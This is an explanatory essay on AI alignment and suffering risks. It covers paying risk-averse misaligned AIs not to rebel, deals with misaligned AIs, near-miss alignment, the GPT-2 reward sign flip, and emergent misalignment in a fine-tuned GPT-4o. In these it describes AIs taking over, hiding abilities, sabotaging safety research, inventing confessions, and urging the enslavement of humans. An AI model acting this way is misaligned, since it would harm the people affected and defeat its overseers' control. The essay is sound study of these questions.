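A taste for risk makes conflict more likely, so it might help to train AIs to be risk-averse. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends AIs that value each extra dollar or unit of computing power less than the one before. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, so if it turned out to be misaligned, people could pay it a modest amount not to rebel.

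Suppose a misaligned AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and will get nothing if it fails. If it is indifferent to risk, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. Forethought instead suggests training it to value wealth of w dollars at

1 − e^(−0.01w).

This value approaches 1 as w grows, so even the whole universe is worth no more than 1, and an even chance of getting it is worth about 0.5. Suppose people offer the AI x dollars to cooperate, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will keep their word. It prefers to cooperate if

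0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which requires x to be above 100 × ln 51, or about $393. (Forethought gives $394.) Spread over time at an interest rate of 10%, this comes to about 10 cents a day.

The amount depends on how much the AI trusts people. If it thought they were 90% likely to pay, $81 would be enough, but at 49% no sum would be enough, because even a promise of the whole universe would be worth just 0.49. The AI must think payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. The approach is therefore useless against an AI that is almost certain to win, but it may work on earlier and weaker AIs, which could then help people deal with the stronger ones.

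An AI can be too risk-averse to cooperate. If it valued wealth at 1 − e^(−0.1w), it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. A much less risk-averse AI would still be affordable. With 0.000001 in place of 0.1, the AI would want about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could be cheap for superintelligent work.

Risk aversion should also make wars between AIs less likely, because it widens the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. In the earlier dispute over a prize worth 100, those settlements gave A between 50 and 70 if neither side minded risk. If both sides value points the way Forethought's AI values dollars, A will settle for anything above about 38 and B will let A have up to about 81, so the range grows from 20 points to 43. If only A is averse to risk, the range runs from about 38 to 70, and a tough opponent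 may be able to push A well below 50, which would be a real disadvantage if A were the aligned AI.

Developers might not be able to instil this preference in an AI they had failed to align. Forethought is cautiously optimistic because a rough approximation would be enough and the right answers are easy to reward. Developers know whether an AI should prefer $40 to a particular gamble, but they often can't tell whether its advice is honest. However, an AI that secretly wanted control of the universe could still choose the $40 every time. Even an honest preference for $40 might not carry over to a choice about world domination, which is very different from the gambles in training. Some AIs may also want things that money can't buy, such as revenge.

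### Trading with misaligned AIs

People could also offer trades to AIs with other attitudes to risk, as long as the AIs want something that people can easily provide. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that modest or even trivial resources would satisfy many AIs that want reward or something similar. A reward-seeker that cares only about the reward for what it is doing now doesn't need to control the world to get it. Its copies don't share a goal, so they have less reason to conspire. Redwood Research still thinks such AIs could cause some of the same catastrophes as more ambitious ones, and would pose an enormous risk once they were far more capable than humans.

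Forethought proposes paying AIs for admitting that they are misaligned and for helping to align their successors, as well as for good behaviour. An admission would let researchers study the AI and take precautions. If an AI turned out to be aligned, paying it would cost people little, because it would probably spend the money on things people value.

Lack of trust is a serious barrier to such deals. Developers control what an AI sees and remembers, and they routinely test models in invented situations, so a model offered payment has good reason to suspect another test. It also can't sue the company if it doesn't get paid. Forethought recommends that companies make public commitments and build a long record of honouring deals with AIs, but a new model has to learn about that record from data the company selected.

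People would also find it hard to check what they had paid for. Safety research can contain subtle sabotage that only an equally capable AI would notice, and an AI that wants money could invent bad motives to claim the reward for confessing. Developers could pay only for confessions they can confirm, such as when an AI demonstrates an ability it had been hiding. But an AI whose bad motives left no such evidence would then have little reason to confess.

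A trade could also concern suffering directly. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of taking over and cares only about how many paperclips it makes. People promise to devote 1% of the world's resources to paperclips if they stay in control. In return, the AI promises not to run any software that suffers if it wins, even though this would cut its paperclip production by 0.5%. Both sides should want this deal. On average, the AI gains 0.7 × 1% = 0.7% of the world's resources and gives up 0.3 × 0.5% = 0.15%.

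But after a successful takeover, nobody could make the AI keep a promise to spare people. People would have to know beforehand that it had bound itself, or understand it well enough to predict that it would keep its word, and they can't do either with present models. How much the AI would give up by keeping its promise also depends on what it wants. An AI that wants to make paperclips would lose only a little efficiency by sparing people, while a spiteful AI would give up some of the harm it wanted power to inflict. If developers could prevent spite early in training, they would have a better chance of bargaining for mercy later.

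## Can partial success at alignment make suffering worse?

An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips might create few minds that can feel anything, whereas an AI that has learned to care about people in a slightly wrong way could fill planets with minds and make their lives miserable. If so, suffering could rise at first as alignment improves, because indifferent AIs would give way to AIs that get human values almost right.

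Brian Tomasik, who writes on the website Reducing Suffering, calls it a near miss when partial success at alignment makes suffering worse. In one example, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it builds abnormal brains that suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. The AI is not cruel, but a paperclip maximiser would never have tried to create these minds.

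An AI could also learn the wrong priorities. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, note that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because they might cause improper dreams. An AI that had learned its values from those people might have kept the pain to prevent the dreams. Sotala and Gloor argue that "small changes to a recipe for utopia" could lead to much more suffering than a superintelligence with goals completely unlike ours.

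People already produce near misses without AI. Some Buddhists free captive animals out of compassion, and this has created a trade in which hunters trap birds to sell for release, then catch them again. Compassion presumably prevents more suffering than it causes, but Tomasik doubts we can count on the same from a very powerful AI.

### When more alignment work would hurt

Tomasik compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a government collects no tax at a rate of 0% or 100%, but a lot in between. With no alignment research, an AI's goals would be too far from human values for a near miss, and with perfect research they would match those values exactly, so the risk is highest somewhere in the middle.

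Suppose, for illustration, that an indifferent AI causes 10 units of suffering on average, a near miss 100 and a fully aligned AI 1.

| Alignment work | Indifferent | Near miss | Aligned | Average suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 60% | 10% | 30% | 16.3 |
| More | 40% | 20% | 40% | 24.4 |
| Much more | 20% | 10% | 70% | 12.7 |

With these numbers, alignment work that prevents an indifferent AI reduces suffering only if it produces a near miss less than one time in eleven. Work that turns near misses into aligned AIs always helps. The type of alignment work therefore matters as well as the amount. Tomasik thinks people worried about near misses would probably achieve more by studying how to avoid them than by supporting or opposing alignment research in general.

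The result depends on assuming that a near miss is ten times as bad as indifference, which Tomasik does not claim. An AI that creates depressed minds might still have learned enough about human values to avoid torturing anyone, while a paperclip maximiser would simulate torture if it were useful. Other nearly aligned AIs might misunderstand what makes a mind conscious and create very few minds that can feel. If near misses caused only 10 units of suffering on average, more alignment work would never increase suffering in this example.

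The risk also depends on whether people can still correct the AI. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik suggests that the risk may be highest when an AI's goals are close to human values but people no longer control it. If they did control it, they should notice the suffering minds and fix the problem, and an intent-aligned AI would want them to. Near misses are therefore mainly an argument against having an AI act forever on a fixed description of human values. They are a weaker argument against AIs that keep checking what their overseers want, though overseers may not notice or care about suffering inside a computer.

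### A reversed sign

The most extreme near miss is an error that makes an AI pursue the opposite of its intended goal. Let V be a formula that scores every possible future by human values. If a programmer leaves out a minus sign, an AI built to maximise V might maximise −V instead. The more accurately V describes what people care about, the worse the result would be.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a similar case on a much smaller scale. People chose the best of four continuations of a text, and a language model learned to write what they liked. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from natural language. Then a bug in reorganised code flipped the sign of the reward. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing coherent text. The instructions had told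 people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text.

The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished. They later suggested a mechanism like the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line. With one, the people rating the text could have stopped the training as soon as they saw what the model was writing.

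The case shows that a flipped sign can make a model produce fluent text optimized for the lowest ratings. But GPT-2 could not hide the problem or stop anyone from switching it off. In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion of the case, one participant reported making this mistake many times and usually finding that the system failed to learn. The participant estimated a less than one-in-a-million chance that an AI that starts out knowing nothing would kill everyone before anyone noticed. Such an AI would need time to learn how to deceive its developers.

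Another participant's estimate was closer to one in 30,000, because developers might be negligent or an AI might learn faster than expected. The lower estimate also depends on the AI starting with no knowledge. The participant who gave it found the error more plausible if developers inserted a goal into an AI that already knew a lot, but seriously doubted that anyone would build AI that way. Today's language models fit neither description, because they learn a lot from text before reinforcement learning begins, and developers then shape their behaviour gradually instead of inserting a goal.

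Developers can also reverse a goal on purpose. When a company tested whether its drug-discovery software could find poisons, the software took less than six hours to find one of the most potent known chemical weapons and many molecules that the model predicted would be deadlier. A model's ability to avoid harm can evidently be used to cause it. But values that a neural network has learned from examples may not depend on a single sign that can be flipped, and errors in them would probably be subtler than a complete reversal.

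Even a tiny chance of a reversal could matter to people who mainly want to prevent suffering. Tomasik supposes that the future will contain only a millionth of the suffering it could. An AI that opposed suffering could at most remove that millionth, while an AI with the sign reversed would create as much suffering as possible. If the chance of a reversal is greater than one in a million, by this calculation it would be better not to give the AI any concern for suffering. Reversing the goal of making paperclips would do little damage, because the future will contain hardly any paperclips by default for the AI to remove.

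Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and draws no overall conclusion from it. Both figures are guesses, and nobody can estimate the chance of a reversal precisely enough to know whether it is above one in a million. The calculation also covers only what goes into an AI's goal, but Tomasik suspects it is quite valuable for people who can study these problems to care about suffering.

### Something for rivals to threaten

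Even an AI with exactly the right values could make suffering more likely, because rivals bargaining with it would have a reason to threaten whatever people dread most. Rivals of a paperclip maximiser would instead threaten to destroy paperclips, which hurts nobody. Sotala and Gloor describe a superintelligence that creates large numbers of suffering minds to extort an opponent that cares about them.

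Threats to cause suffering are a danger only if one powerful agent cares about suffering and another is willing to exploit that concern. If no powerful agent cared about suffering, no agent would gain anything by threatening to cause it. In this respect, a world where developers have aligned half of the powerful AIs could be worse than one where they have aligned none.

However, threats are worth making only if the target sometimes gives in, so rivals might rarely threaten an AI they know would refuse. Surrogate goals could redirect any remaining threats. An aligned AI could also defend people against attackers, which an indifferent one has no reason to do.

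### What an indifferent AI might do

An indifferent AI might cause more suffering than the paperclip example suggests. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and Sotala and Gloor point out that it may be the simplest way to make a worker robot avoid damage. If so, an AI that didn't care about suffering would build robots that feel pain. It might leave out joy, which encourages people to play and so develop skills and friendships that a robot with one job may not need.

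The AI might also simulate the evolution of life on many planets to estimate how common other civilisations are. Detailed simulations could repeat all the hunger and predation that animals have endured on Earth. If several misaligned AIs fought each other, they might build soldiers that could suffer.

Nobody knows how many minds such an AI would need. Tomasik thinks paperclip factories might be monotonous places run by simple machines, with few conflicts or accidents. How much suffering they would contain depends largely on how simple a mind can be and still suffer.

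An aligned AI could also prevent suffering from other sources. Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence with nobody above it could prevent almost any bad outcome, including those that competition would otherwise produce. For example, if anxious digital workers were more productive than happy ones, companies that used them would beat the rest unless someone stopped them. An aligned AI could also restrain sadists and reduce the suffering of wild animals. Since most people don't want vast numbers of minds to suffer, Sotala and Gloor conclude that ordinary alignment research probably reduces s-risks, though they also warn about near misses.

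Whether partial success makes suffering worse depends on which values people give the AI. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that aligning powerful AI with society's present values could lock in their flaws, including a lack of concern for suffering. According to *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016), an AI built to create as much happiness as possible could be as reckless about suffering as a paperclip maximiser. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that each second of delay in colonising space wastes 10^14 potential lives. An AI acting on this estimate might send out robots that suffer instead of taking time to design ones that don't.

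Tomasik once tried to compare a rogue AI with one inspired by human values, using made-up amounts of suffering:

| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worker robots and parts of the AI itself | 20 | 30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | 80 | 60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | 10 | – |
| Simulations that people value for themselves | – | 100 |
| Sadists with computing power | – | 15 |
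| Wild animals, real and simulated | – | 3.2 |
| Discovering how to make the universe larger | 100 | 70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | −50 |
| Total | 210 | 228.2 |

The totals are almost equal, and small changes to the estimates reverse which is larger. If simulations that people value, such as games with conscious monsters, caused 50 units instead of 100, the human-inspired total would fall to about 178. The comparison also leaves out near misses, which Tomasik discusses separately. The table is useful mainly as a list of what would have to be estimated, not as a reason to prefer either AI.

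### Keeping the worst outcomes out of reach

People can make near misses less dangerous without first settling whether alignment raises or lowers suffering on balance. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an entry by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, recommends keeping an AI's design far from any design that would lead to a fate worse than death, so that a single sign error or successful threat would not be enough to cause one.

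Developers can't keep an AI's design far from every catastrophic one, because an AI powerful enough to save the world is always close in design to one that could destroy it. But most simple goals would lead an AI to kill people, not torture them. Since few goals would lead to the worst outcomes, developers may be able to keep an AI's design far from any that would cause them.

One possible solution is to give the AI the goal V + W, where W treats some harmless event, such as a particular string of characters being written on paper, as worse than anything else. If the sign flipped, the AI would fill the universe with paper bearing that string. W would also work as a surrogate goal. But Yudkowsky explains that a clever AI would see that W was the only reason anyone would cause this event, and would leave W out of its successor's goal. It might be better for W to penalize a harmless event that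 would occasionally happen anyway, and to penalize it lightly enough that the AI doesn't neglect everything else to prevent it.

Yudkowsky prefers that early AIs have no complete description of human values. They would carry out limited tasks and avoid all side effects their operators hadn't approved. If they learned from human labels, death and everything worse than death would get the same label. An AI with the sign of its objective flipped might then aim for something terrible, but it would have no particular reason to choose torture over a quick death. In OpenAI's experiment, the rating instructions similarly determined what the flipped model wrote.

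The drawback of this protection, as one reader of the entry pointed out, is that such an AI would be indifferent between a catastrophe and something much worse. An AI negotiating for a government would be as willing to risk a war that ended in endless torture as one that killed everyone quickly. Another reader doubted that an AI could learn what people value without learning just as much about what they hate, since it would learn both from the same comparisons. An AI that has to bargain over people's lives may be safer if it understands the worst outcomes and has strong protection against extortion than if it knows nothing about them.

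Sotala and Gloor suggest giving an AI a fallback goal that would take over if its main goal failed certain safety checks. The fallback should be simple and unambitious, because a future without vast suffering is much easier to specify than a utopia. But they warn against giving the AI a fallback goal of reducing suffering, since rivals could then create suffering to force the AI to do what they wanted.

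### A short step to a malicious persona

Yudkowsky's advice is hard to apply to language models, because they are trained on many accounts of what people fear. Developers could filter some of these accounts out of the training data, but a model that had learned nothing about cruelty would be bad at recognising it. That leaves developers hoping that small errors in training won't make a model pursue what it has learned people hate.

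Experiments since 2025 are discouraging on this point. That year, Jan Betley and other researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming and said that AIs should enslave humans. As with the malicious personas described earlier, nobody had to specify an evil goal or flip a sign. A model that has learned how a good assistant behaves seems to have also learned how a bad one behaves, and a narrow change in training can be enough to make it act like the bad one.

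These models were still very different from an AI maximising −V. They behaved badly only some of the time, and more like villains in fiction than like agents with a consistent plan to cause suffering. The researchers also found the change by asking the models ordinary questions. The experiments are therefore better evidence that small errors can make a model malicious than that such errors would produce the worst possible outcome.

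The effect also depended on what the training examples implied. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, GPT-4o learned to write it without becoming malicious. Developers may be able to prevent some near misses by making clear in the training data why an unusual request is harmless. They could also test a model on unrelated questions during narrow training, and stop training as soon as its answers turn hostile.
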